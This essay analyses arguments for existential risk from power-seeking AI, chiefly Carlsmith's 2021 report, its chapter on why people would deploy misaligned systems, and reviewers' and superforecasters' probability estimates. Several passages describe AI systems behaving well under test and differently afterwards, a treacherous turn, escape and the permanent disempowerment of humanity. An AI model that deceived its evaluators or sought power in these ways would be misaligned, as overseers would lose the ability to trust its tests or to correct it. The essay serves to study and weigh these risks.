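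The published record partly supports Dai. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled racing developers in 2013, and Sotala was listing reasons for voluntary release by 2016, so nobody invented these ideas to defend the argument against Garfinkel. But the people who had them did not base the main case for catastrophe on them. The argument later relied on these ideas more heavily, and ideas strong enough to supplement the original case may be too weak to replace it.

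A reader of Adamczewski's analysis also objected that the old and new arguments cannot be neatly separated. Fear of an arms race counts as one of the newer concerns, the reader noted, but people race because they expect a sudden jump in capability to reward whoever gets there first. If developers believed that progress would be gradual and the winner's lead small, they would have less reason to cut corners. Someone who no longer expects a jump therefore cannot keep every argument about racing unchanged. Ordinary commercial competition would remain, and a mistaken belief that a jump was coming would still be enough to start a race.

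The field's reasons may have changed because its members did. In the same online discussion, one participant thought that few individuals had changed their views since 2017, but that younger researchers with a background in machine learning had arrived and tended to agree with Christiano. If so, the newcomers could have brought different reasons without anyone having reasoned badly. Shah, one of the participant's examples, replied that neither he nor the others named had come from machine learning. He said they had chosen a machine learning approach because they disagreed with the one favoured by Yudkowsky's institute. He also said his experience was closer to that of Garfinkel, who remembered a real change in average opinion.

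Garfinkel's memory of that change weakens his charge in one respect. He recalled that a few years earlier many in the movement had thought the risk very high and expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly and soon. By 2020, he believed, they had become less confident of a jump, had taken up a wider range of causes and were less gloomy in general. If the concern fell when the argument for it weakened, it did not stay constant, and the warning sign was absent. The timing troubled him because many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some had, so new evidence could not fully explain why people had changed their minds only recently. He concluded that something had gone wrong in the community's reasoning, but he was not sure what.

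Recollections like these can't show how many people changed their reasons. In June 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of researchers' views on different scenarios for an AI catastrophe. A single survey can show how much researchers disagreed, which is relevant to whether the field still had one main argument. To find out whether their views had changed, someone would have had to ask the same people the same questions before and after the criticism.

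Garfinkel no longer found the arguments that people had worked out in detail convincing. He thought the newer arguments were more plausible than Bostrom's, but his main complaint was that so little had been written about them. Many existed only as a couple of recent blog posts, and he told Lempel that he would not feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending, or large numbers of career changes, on that basis alone.

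## Carlsmith's 2021 report: deployment gets its own argument

In April 2021, Carlsmith released a detailed account of the kind Garfinkel had found missing. His report covers the argument for the danger from beginning to end and includes a chapter on why people would deploy dangerous systems.

Carlsmith wrote the report for readers who needed convincing. When he left Open Philanthropy in 2025, he recalled that his team had wanted to lay out the foundation's reasoning about AI so that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust its staff could follow it, and then either accept it or show where it went wrong. Such a reader will not fill in a missing step out of sympathy. Most earlier writers on voluntary release were addressing people who already took the danger seriously, which probably made it easier to leave release out of the main argument.

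### The six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves but is not an APS system because its model covers only the board.

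Carlsmith considers what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a credence, or personal probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they met once deployed, will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
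| 4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The chance of catastrophe therefore comes to about 5 percent, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit the premises. He warns that the figure is unstable. It ranges from about 1 to about 40 percent with low and high estimates for the premises, and his own central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He invites readers who disagree with his forecast of AI progress to use their own. A reader who was certain of the first premise but accepted his probabilities for the others would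 get 8 percent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he had become more confident that people would deploy dangerous systems or had changed his mind about something else.

### Where deployment comes in

The report has a chapter on deployment but no separate premise or credence for it. Premises 2, 3 and 4 each mention deployment.

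Premise 2 contributes least to the argument about deployment. When Carlsmith assigns it 80 percent, he words it as a claim about incentives to build APS systems, and his reasons concern how useful planning and strategic awareness would be. He also uses "incentives" in a weak sense. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, there are incentives in his sense to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer a fireproof one.

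Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks, so it could be true even if nobody deployed anything. But some of Carlsmith's reasons for it are about the people who decide whether to deploy. They may find a misaligned system attractive to deploy because they overestimate their control over it, or because competition has made them willing to accept the risk.

Carlsmith doesn't give a separate credence for deployment, but premise 4 implies a minimum because it requires deployment. The premise can be true only if some misaligned system has gained real influence. Since Carlsmith gives it 65 percent, he must think deployment at least 65 percent likely, given the first three premises. His estimate for deployment could be higher, because some of his doubts about premise 4 concern what happens afterwards. For example, a deployed system might lack the ability to do a trillion dollars'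 worth of damage.

The missing probability for deployment could change the total a good deal. If a sceptic like Pinker accepted every other figure but gave deployment only a 10 percent chance, premise 4 could be no more than 10 percent likely, and the total would fall from about 5 percent to at most 0.8 percent.

Whether a system is aligned depends partly on where people deploy it, so one cannot settle alignment first and then turn to deployment. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith called a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually receives, even if it would not be safe in every conceivable situation. The same program might therefore be aligned while a laboratory uses it offline to answer chemistry questions, and misaligned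 once a bank lets it move money.

A separate premise for deployment might also have distorted the total. Carlsmith observes that people hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. In an appendix he reduces the argument to three premises with credences of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent, but he tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions, so this is not an independent check. Without a number for deployment, however, a critic cannot tell how much of the 5 percent depends on it. Carlsmith put the step more bluntly in the talk than in his premises. His fourth claim there begins "we will, in fact, deploy misaligned systems".

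Escape was prominent in the older arguments but has a minor part in Carlsmith's report, which calls it "unintentional deployment". An escape is compatible with the premises if people would have wanted to deploy the system. If nobody would have wanted to, it falls outside them, and Carlsmith covers it with the extra percentage point or two he adds for exceptions. These also include systems that people build and deploy purely out of scientific curiosity. He grants that some systems might escape, but he thinks the main risk is that people will find misaligned systems too attractive not to use.

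### The case against deployment

The chapter opens with reasons to expect people to hold back from deployment. Besides the planes that nobody would fly, Carlsmith considers a house-cleaning robot. If engineers cannot give it the right objectives, he expects companies to have trouble making a profitable robot, rather than robots to kill large numbers of cats. He thinks self-driving cars will probably be quite safe by the time they are common, and perhaps safer than they need to be, since they could have replaced more dangerous human drivers earlier. Something like misalignment also made GPT-3 less useful. It appeared to contain a lot of medical knowledge, but users had difficulty getting at it, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text rather than to be helpful.

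Failures are also expensive. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. In the worst cases, the decision-makers and their families would be among the victims, so everyone working on a doomsday virus, for example, has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory.

This version of Pinker's objection is better than his own. Pinker relied on the good sense of engineers, while Carlsmith adds customers, regulators and the fear of death, which would restrain even a foolish engineer. But the Boeing case also counts against the objection. Boeing risked all those consequences and still sold the aircraft, because consequences deter only people who expect to face them.

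Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, makes a similar case about current companies, arguing that the pressure to release new models has also created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. That is plausible for faults that users notice. Carlsmith had already granted that a system has to understand and follow instructions to be worth much, so he sets aside systems that behave too badly for anyone to want them. He concentrates on systems that behave well whenever good behaviour is useful but would seek power in other circumstances. Competition could even produce more of these systems if it led companies to remove only the faults that customers see.

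### The developer's decision

To explain why anyone would deploy such a system, Carlsmith imagines a laboratory or government that has just finished one. The system is misaligned, though the people in charge may not know this. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap the project. Their choice depends on how likely they think misalignment is, and on what they expect to gain or lose either way.

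Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked, how good their tools are, and how closely the tests resemble real use. Earlier failures will make them more suspicious, while a system that manipulates its tests may reassure them. They may hope for profit, power, prestige, cures, cleaner energy, or the thrill of discovery. They may also want to keep up with a rival or stop someone else from deploying first. They have to weigh these benefits against lawsuits, regulation, an unreliable product, and harm to themselves and everyone else.

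A company can profit for years from a misaligned system that will eventually seek power, and may expect to contain the system when it does. Its managers could therefore see a reason to use the system even if they believe it is misaligned.

A sensible developer can want to release a system when the public would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer believes its system has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. The developer will gain 10 if the system is aligned and lose 100 if it is not. The expected value of release is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or +4.5, so the developer releases the system. If society as a whole would also gain 10 from an aligned system but would lose 10,000 from a misaligned one, the expected value to society is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10,000, or about −490.

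The developer breaks even when the chance of misalignment is 9.1 percent, and society breaks even at 0.1 percent. Between those figures, the developer has reason to release a system that society has reason to withhold. Better tests do not necessarily help. If they lowered the estimate from 5 percent to 1 percent, release would be worth +8.9 to the developer and still about −90 to society.

Legal liability would help more, because it makes the developer pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. To deter release at a 5 percent risk, liability would have to raise the developer's loss from 100 to more than 190. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages if humanity had permanently lost control, so the law has to act before release to prevent the worst outcomes.

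The example is unfair to the developer in assuming that society gains no more than the developer does. An aligned system that cured common diseases would be worth far more to the public than to its owner. If society stood to gain more than about 526, release would be good for society too, even at a 5 percent risk. The argument works only if the losses the developer ignores outweigh the benefits it ignores. They probably do if the loss is permanent, because it would then also destroy later benefits.

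### Rivals and the number of developers

In the example, a developer who holds back neither gains nor loses anything. Under competition, a developer who holds back may lose the market to a rival. If that means a loss of 5, the break-even risk rises from 9.1 to 13.6 percent. The rival may respond by taking more risk itself, which increases the pressure on the first developer. Carlsmith describes this as a feedback loop in which every competitor must either accept more risk or drop out.

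Like Russell, Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change, though he grants that a developer, unlike someone who burns fuel, may suffer badly and soon. He answers that one release may add very little to the total danger, even if many releases together lead to catastrophe. He also says some people will knowingly risk death for power, glory, military victory or a scientific discovery, especially if they think the risk is small.

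These pressures do not always lead companies to neglect safety. Carlsmith observes that being first to market is valuable in pharmaceuticals too, yet drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. He suggests that regulation, liability and market forces have kept minimum standards high enough. He calls it a "substantially further question" which competitive pressures will apply to a given kind of AI, and remarks that game theory differs from political reality. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because the chapter shows that releasing a dangerous system could benefit a developer but does not measure how strong the pressures are or how much regulation would be enough to offset them.

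The number of developers matters because they will differ in caution and judgement. Carlsmith mentions the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. To continue the invented example, suppose that five laboratories have similar systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. Even on selfish grounds, none of them should release its system, because the risk is above the break-even point of 9.1 percent. The laboratories estimate the risk at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 percent. The average estimate is correct, but the two laboratories with estimates below 9.1 percent release their systems.

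Laboratories that spend less on safety may also advance faster, which would leave the least careful developers with the most powerful systems. But Carlsmith points out that responsible developers often have more money and talent. The laboratories' failures may also be correlated. If alignment turns out to be easy, it will be easy for all of them, so having many developers will add little risk.

### The engineered chimpanzees

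The third factor is that these systems will prove useful in testing. Carlsmith thinks even reckless developers will test a system extensively before they deploy it, but good results will make deployment harder to resist. In his analogy, scientists have created chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than people. They keep the animals in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. If the rewards are right, the chimpanzees will design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise winning military strategies. But they do not care about people, and would seize power if it brought them more food and entertainment.

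Then a pandemic breaks out, and everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. Carlsmith thinks the pressure to use them would be very strong. Other people would want the chimpanzees' help to win an election or make a billion dollars, and anyone who refused to use them would lose to someone who did. Even if the chimpanzees cooperated sincerely at first, people would rely on them in more and more ways until some of them had a good opportunity to take power.

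The analogy has an advantage over Bostrom's sandbox story because it doesn't require anyone to be fooled. The scientists know what the chimpanzees are like, and the reader can still imagine using them. The analogy is therefore a direct reply to the view that only idiots would deploy a system they knew to be dangerous.

The chimpanzee example, however, makes the first use much more believable than the later ones. A government could ask the chimpanzees for a vaccine design, have human scientists test it, and manufacture it in human factories. The chimpanzees would have real influence by Carlsmith's definition, since people would be acting on their advice, but they would be far from running the health service. The argument needs something like Sotala's point, that people stop checking advice that has never been wrong, to get from that influence to control.

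The story also begins when the chimpanzees already exist. The governments that forbid inheritable changes to the human genome would presumably want to forbid this experiment too, and a ban would be easiest before there was a pandemic to cure.

Chimpanzees and software differ in ways that affect the argument. Chimpanzees breed slowly, and guards could watch all of them, whereas thieves can copy a program and run it anywhere. The scientists also know that their animals want food and entertainment, while developers may not know what their system wants. But developers can retrain a program, restrict its abilities and run the same test on it thousands of times. On balance, the analogy is good evidence that people would be tempted, but weaker evidence about what governments would do, because governments barely appear in it.

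### Deception as one factor among four

Bostrom's account of the release relied entirely on the treacherous turn, which becomes the last of Carlsmith's four factors. Carlsmith mentions the term in a footnote to his chapter on alignment. A system that wanted the influence deployment brings might behave well in tests, and it might also appeal to people's consciences by arguing that it was wrong to confine it. Carlsmith adds that such an appeal could be justified and still serve the system's purposes.

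The disaster in the sandbox story depends on deception. Carlsmith's argument holds without it, because a system may behave well sincerely and then meet situations that nobody tested, or its owners may suspect the truth and deploy it anyway. He is rather doubtful about deception. When explaining his 40 percent for premise 3, he calls deception a "fairly specific behavior", since the system has to care about what happens after the test, have enough to gain from deployment, and escape detection by people looking for exactly this. He expects weaker systems to attempt it clumsily first, much as children tell lies that adults see through.

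Carlsmith quotes one real case of a system that behaved differently in tests, and it involved no planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms multiplied. After each mutation he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it multiplied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there. When Ofria varied the test so that they could not easily recognise it, they evolved to play dead at random, so some slipped through and multiplied quickly afterwards.

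This shows that selecting for good test results can produce something that passes the test without having the quality the test was meant to measure. But Ofria discovered what had happened, so it does not show that people would be helpless. Like the language models that act differently during evaluations, his organisms misbehaved outside the test at once instead of waiting until they were too strong to stop.

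Giving deception a smaller role makes the argument harder to refute but less forceful. A critic who shows that developers can catch a deceptive AI has answered Bostrom's story but only a quarter of Carlsmith's list. But Bostrom gave a reason why even the most careful laboratory would fail, whereas Carlsmith relies more on laboratories being careless, hurried or selfish, and people know many ways to restrain such laboratories.

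### Going ahead after a warning

Garfinkel had expected gradual progress to reveal the problem in time, and hoped that people would not "plough ahead" with systems that kept failing. Carlsmith quotes this in his chapter on correction and gives three reasons to doubt it.

People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If they penalise a system for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. The warnings may become rarer just because more capable systems are better at predicting which behaviour will get them caught. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that at some point nearly all the world's cautious developers will know that existing systems are prone to seek power, while less cautious ones use those systems anyway.

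Carlsmith again cites climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but the problem keeps growing. He notes that AI accidents might be quicker, more direct and easier to trace to a culprit. A government would probably act faster against a company whose system had just caused a trillion dollars of damage than against a slow rise in temperature. He allows for this in his estimates. His first reason for thinking premise 4 might be false is that he expects a good number of warnings before any failure on that scale, and people may respond to them adequately.

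### What the critics contributed

Carlsmith lists Pinker, Zador and LeCun, Shah and Garfinkel among the people whose objections he wanted to take into account. His argument does not require progress to be sudden or one system to get far ahead of the rest, which was the assumption they had attacked most effectively. Because he no longer assumes a machine that nobody can stop, his argument requires people to keep deploying AI systems.

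Carlsmith's footnotes show how much he owed to Garfinkel. He believes Garfinkel gave him the example of the house-cleaning robot that nobody would buy, and he took many of his reasons for doubting that the economy will need APS systems from Garfinkel's unpublished list. But he also thanks Garfinkel for emphasising externalities, and thanks him, Nick Beckstead and Carl Shulman for discussing people's willingness to risk death, so Garfinkel contributed to both sides of the chapter. The footnotes show that Carlsmith worked out the argument for deployment in conversation with someone who doubted the original case. They do not prove that he would have left the chapter out if nobody had criticised the older arguments, or that Garfinkel found the result convincing.

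### Carlsmith's later work

The six premises have barely changed. Carlsmith (2023), in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, again describes many actors with widely varying levels of social responsibility, and finds it plausible that dangerous systems will "end up deployed anyway". Thorstad reproduces the premises from the version that appeared as a book chapter in 2025. The summary of the 2021 report uses the same condensed wording. In this wording, the second premise is only about building, and the fourth no longer contains the word "deployed". The deployment step remains only in the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy", in the middle of a premise about the difficulty of alignment. Someone who knew only the condensed wording could easily miss that Carlsmith had argued for the step.

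In November 2025, as he prepared to join the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith put the chance that such technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought Anthropic was no more immune than its competitors to racing and other bad incentives, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. The only viable justification he could see for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it anyway. He joined because he thought he could help there and because he judged the company good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. In his decision model, the belief that others will go ahead had become the strongest reason for someone who fully accepts the danger to go ahead too.

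Carlsmith's main revision concerns whether that belief makes racing inevitable. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he considers two rival countries. One believes the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is going to race, the country should race too, since it would prefer to win and winning would be safer than losing. But if the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that risk.

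One can check this by giving each outcome a value. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, its own dominance at 1, its rival's dominance at 0.2, and a world that neither dominates at 0.8. Suppose also that a country racing alone always finishes first, and that each has an even chance if both race. These values and assumptions are invented, but the risk estimates are Carlsmith's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
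|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Country races | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 plus half of 0.08 = 0.29 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. If the shared world were worth only 0.5, holding back together would yield 0.45, and each country would do better to race no matter what the other did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, some team always wins and builds its AI, so the teams never all hold back. Carlsmith includes the outcome in which everyone holds back, and so shows that two frightened rivals might stop without anyone forcing them, as long as each trusts the other to stop.

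This weakens the argument from competition, but only for rivals who both understand the risk. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever the other side does and will not want an agreement. Carlsmith considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma. So people's beliefs about the danger, which the 2021 report treats separately from their incentives, also determine what kind of race they are in.

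The essay also discusses the harm of delay. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1 percent. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both, he thinks another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size is easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

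Carlsmith now also thinks a government could require an AI company to prove its system safe at least as thoroughly as the nuclear and aviation industries must, and could forbid it to proceed until a neutral body agreed that the system was safe. This is "vastly more" than companies currently have to do, so AI still lacks rules like those that raised the minimum standard for drugs. International regulation would be harder, because an international inspector would have to examine the secrets of an American system, and the United States would expect those secrets to reach China at once.

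A pause would also be harder to maintain as the number of possible developers grew. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it with less computing power. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably hold others back for a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

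## What the report's reviewers made of the deployment argument

Ben Garfinkel, whose doubts had helped shape Carlsmith's chapter on deployment, found much of it convincing. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other part of the report. He especially liked the analogy of the engineered chimpanzees. Yet he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 0.4 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent.

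Garfinkel had read earlier drafts and talked to Carlsmith about them, and he said that other parts would have moved him more if he had not already known the arguments. His remark therefore partly reflects what was new to him, but it is still good evidence that the chapter could influence a well-informed critic.

### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and twelve let it publish their answers, two of them anonymously. They included philosophers such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewers were not a random sample of experts, and several already worked on AI risk.

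The reviewers gave a rough probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and said whether they found each chapter persuasive. On deployment, they were asked for comments but not for the probability that anyone would deploy a misaligned system. They were asked instead for the probability of "alignment difficulty", the premise that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still "superficially attractive to deploy".

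A reviewer could reject this premise either because aligned systems may be easy to build, or because misaligned systems may be so hard to make attractive that building them is no easier than building aligned ones. Carlsmith's reasoning covers both. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he lists public backlash, regulation, liability and the threat of personal harm among the factors that make a possibly misaligned system less attractive to deploy. A strict new liability law could therefore lower the probability a reviewer gives the premise, even if nobody had learned anything about aligning AI systems.

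Suppose one reviewer is certain that alignment is hard but thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that misaligned systems will look attractive to deploy. Another thinks there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is hard but is certain that misaligned systems will look attractive if it is. Both would put the probability that both claims are true at 40 percent, but the first expects safety to come mostly from caution, and the second expects it to come mostly from engineering.

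The following question, on "high-impact failures" (more than $1 trillion of damage), does require deployment, so a high answer implies that the reviewer thinks deployment is likely. A low answer could mean that the reviewer expects people to leave the systems switched off, or to deploy them and catch problems early.

The reviewers' numbers are not fully independent of Carlsmith's either, because the form listed his figures near the end. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote that he would accept two of them. One was the 40 percent for alignment difficulty, although he thought most of that probability covered only subtle misalignment.

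### Why Garfinkel remained optimistic

Garfinkel gave alignment difficulty 15 percent and called it the most important point of disagreement. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 percent and kept his other answers, his total would have risen from 0.4 to 1.1 percent. He also gave only a 30 percent chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 65 percent, which accounts for about half of the remaining gap between their totals. His lower figures for the last three premises account for the rest.

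He thought training could remove the dangerous kind of misalignment even if it left other faults. In one of his examples, a machine ends up misaligned but poses no threat to humanity. Its trainers penalise it for anything close to violence and for walking through a fire exit, but the training environment has only one fire exit. In a new building, the machine avoids violence but walks through other fire exits, because it learned to avoid only the one in training.

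Garfinkel also doubted that human ambition tells us much about machines. Evolution often rewarded violence. High-end estimates of violent death in the past, as he remembered them, imply that people who left descendants may have committed an average of about 0.25 murders each. Trainers, by contrast, would almost never reward a machine for murder, and could often reward it for letting people switch it off.

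He compared the danger to exploding trousers. Anyone can make a pair by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible method of making trousers would produce them by accident. He left open whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a plane crash, which is a natural way for a plane to fail.

Carlsmith replied that he worried less about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that came from bad motives, because training would then strengthen the motives too. Garfinkel had some sympathy for a related worry, that a machine could work out a dangerous plan internally without first making clumsy attempts that would alert its trainers, but he wanted more analysis than the report contained.

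The chapter on deployment doesn't address this dispute, because it is about what people will do with a misaligned system once they have one. Garfinkel could become much more confident that people would use such a system while still doubting that they would have one. To use invented numbers, suppose he thought there was a 20 percent chance that alignment was hard, and the chapter raised his estimate that misaligned systems would look attractive from 50 to 75 percent. His answer for alignment difficulty would rise from 10 to 15 percent, and his total only from 0.27 to 0.4 percent.

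### Where the reviewers disagreed

The table lists the answers most relevant to deployment. It omits Soares, who objected to dividing the argument into stages and did not answer these questions separately.

| Reviewer | Incentives to build | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 75% | 90% |
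| Neel Nanda | 50% | 70% | 63% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| *Carlsmith* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* |
| David Wallace | 80% | 30% | 95% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 50% |
| David Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | no answer | over 80% |

The reviewers disagreed far less about incentives than about alignment. Their median for incentives was 80 percent, the same as Carlsmith's, and only Thorstad gave a figure below 50 percent. But the question was about incentives to build APS systems of any kind, aligned or not, so their agreement doesn't mean they agreed that people will deploy misaligned ones.

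Thorstad was therefore not directly rejecting the deployment step when he gave it 20 percent. The published summary of his objections mentions unclear definitions of planning and strategic awareness, which suggests that he doubted whether people would need systems of this kind. The figure also has little effect on his total of 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Raising it to Carlsmith's 80 percent would multiply the total by four, while accepting Carlsmith's 40 percent for alignment difficulty would multiply it by 400.

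Wallace and the anonymous engineer disagreed most about what would follow if alignment proved hard. Wallace thought alignment was fairly unlikely to be hard, but was almost certain that if it was, deployed systems would do enormous damage. He must therefore also have been almost certain that people would deploy them. The engineer thought alignment was very likely to be hard but enormous damage was very unlikely, partly because warnings and feedback would prevent it. Garfinkel had expressed a similar hope in 2020, that people would notice the problem in time, but by 2021 he put the probability of such damage at 50 percent.

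### Objections to the chapter

Nanda thought Carlsmith's discussion of deployment relied too much on rational agents weighing downsides against benefits, and that he gave too little attention to bias. Carlsmith does allow for decision-makers who misjudge the danger, but his model begins with a choice based on how likely and how valuable each outcome is. People who have spent years on a project may never make that calculation, or may adjust it until it favours release.

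Wishful thinking affects the remedy as well as the risk. The invented developer gains 10 by releasing an aligned system. If the developer believes there is a 5 percent chance of misalignment, the loss from releasing a misaligned system must exceed 190 to deter release. If wishful thinking lowers that estimate to 1 percent, the loss must exceed 990, even though the machine is no safer. Penalties are therefore a weak defence against people who sincerely underestimate the danger, and independent inspectors with no stake in the project might do more good.

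Bias can also favour caution. Aschenbrenner thought modern societies were much too afraid of new technology. He pointed out that officials had suspended Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. No country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster, although he thought this could have brought vaccination forward by six months or more and given a country that did it a huge competitive advantage. He argued that if competition forces people to take risks, at least one country would have done this.

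The vaccine example is a better historical case than Pinker's falling accident rates, because it shows people holding back before a disaster and despite strong competition. Carlsmith granted that it was helpful, but answered that some research shows less restraint, such as experiments that give dangerous pathogens new abilities. The example also depends on regulators whose permission companies already needed, so it suggests that such regulators can withstand competitive pressure, but not that AI developers would show the same restraint without them.

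Aschenbrenner's second, more fundamental objection was that deployment is most plausible when misalignment is mild, but mild misalignment may not be catastrophic. He expected developers to fix ordinary faults, since a system that ignores its instructions is of little use. People would then deploy only subtly misaligned systems, such as one that maximised economic output but neglected opera. If the misalignment were severe, he thought people would fight the system and probably win, unless it had deceived them for years.

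Carlsmith replied that the chimpanzees could gain a lot of power without deceiving anyone, because they were so useful. He also denied that misalignment had to be either subtle or part of a twenty-year plot. The reply works if a fault can be minor in daily use and serious on rare occasions. An accounting program might do excellent work for years because accounting gave it no chance to seize power, and its owners would have no ordinary reason to get rid of it. But they would need some reason to give it more authority later, and keeping such programs away from weapons and infrastructure would be easier than doing without the programs altogether.

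The anonymous engineer criticised the comparison with climate change, arguing that far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. A treaty among five laboratories is easier to negotiate and enforce than one covering billions of drivers. But each refusal to join is more dangerous, because a single laboratory might cause a catastrophe, while no single driver can ruin the climate. Carlsmith also expected the number of capable developers to grow, so the engineer's point is strongest in the early years.

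Lifland, who put the total risk at 30 percent, thought the report understated the danger. He observed that the premises leave out systems that somebody deploys even though they lack even superficial appeal. A group that wanted to do harm, for instance, might choose a system that no company would sell. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for exceptions could cover such cases only if they are rare.

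Lifland's larger complaint was that the premises encourage readers to picture one system and ask whether it will cause a disaster. He thought readers should instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could disempower it. The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose ten projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a high-impact failure. A reader who pictured a typical project would answer 10 percent, but the chance of at least one failure would be about 65 percent. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important and that the report could have emphasised it more. He resisted Lifland's broader proposal to estimate the chance of a good future, because that would bring in misuse, other disasters and many other issues besides misaligned AI.

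Levinstein wanted more attention paid to the possibility that people would give AI systems power voluntarily. The chapter focuses on a developer deciding whether to deploy a system, but the larger transfer of power may come afterwards, as customers and governments let the system make more of their decisions. A cautious developer could do little about this after selling the system.

### The superforecasters

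Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one took part, and Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. They first answered the questions alone, in September 2022. They then debated them as a team, joined by other superforecasters, and everyone could revise their answers a final time in May 2023.

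| Premise | Carlsmith | Median of the 21, 2022 | Wider group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives to build | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the others. Multiplying the May 2023 medians for the first three gives 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21. The last three come to 0.5 percent, against his 25. (Medians need not multiply to the group's median total, which is why the last row is higher than the product of the column.)

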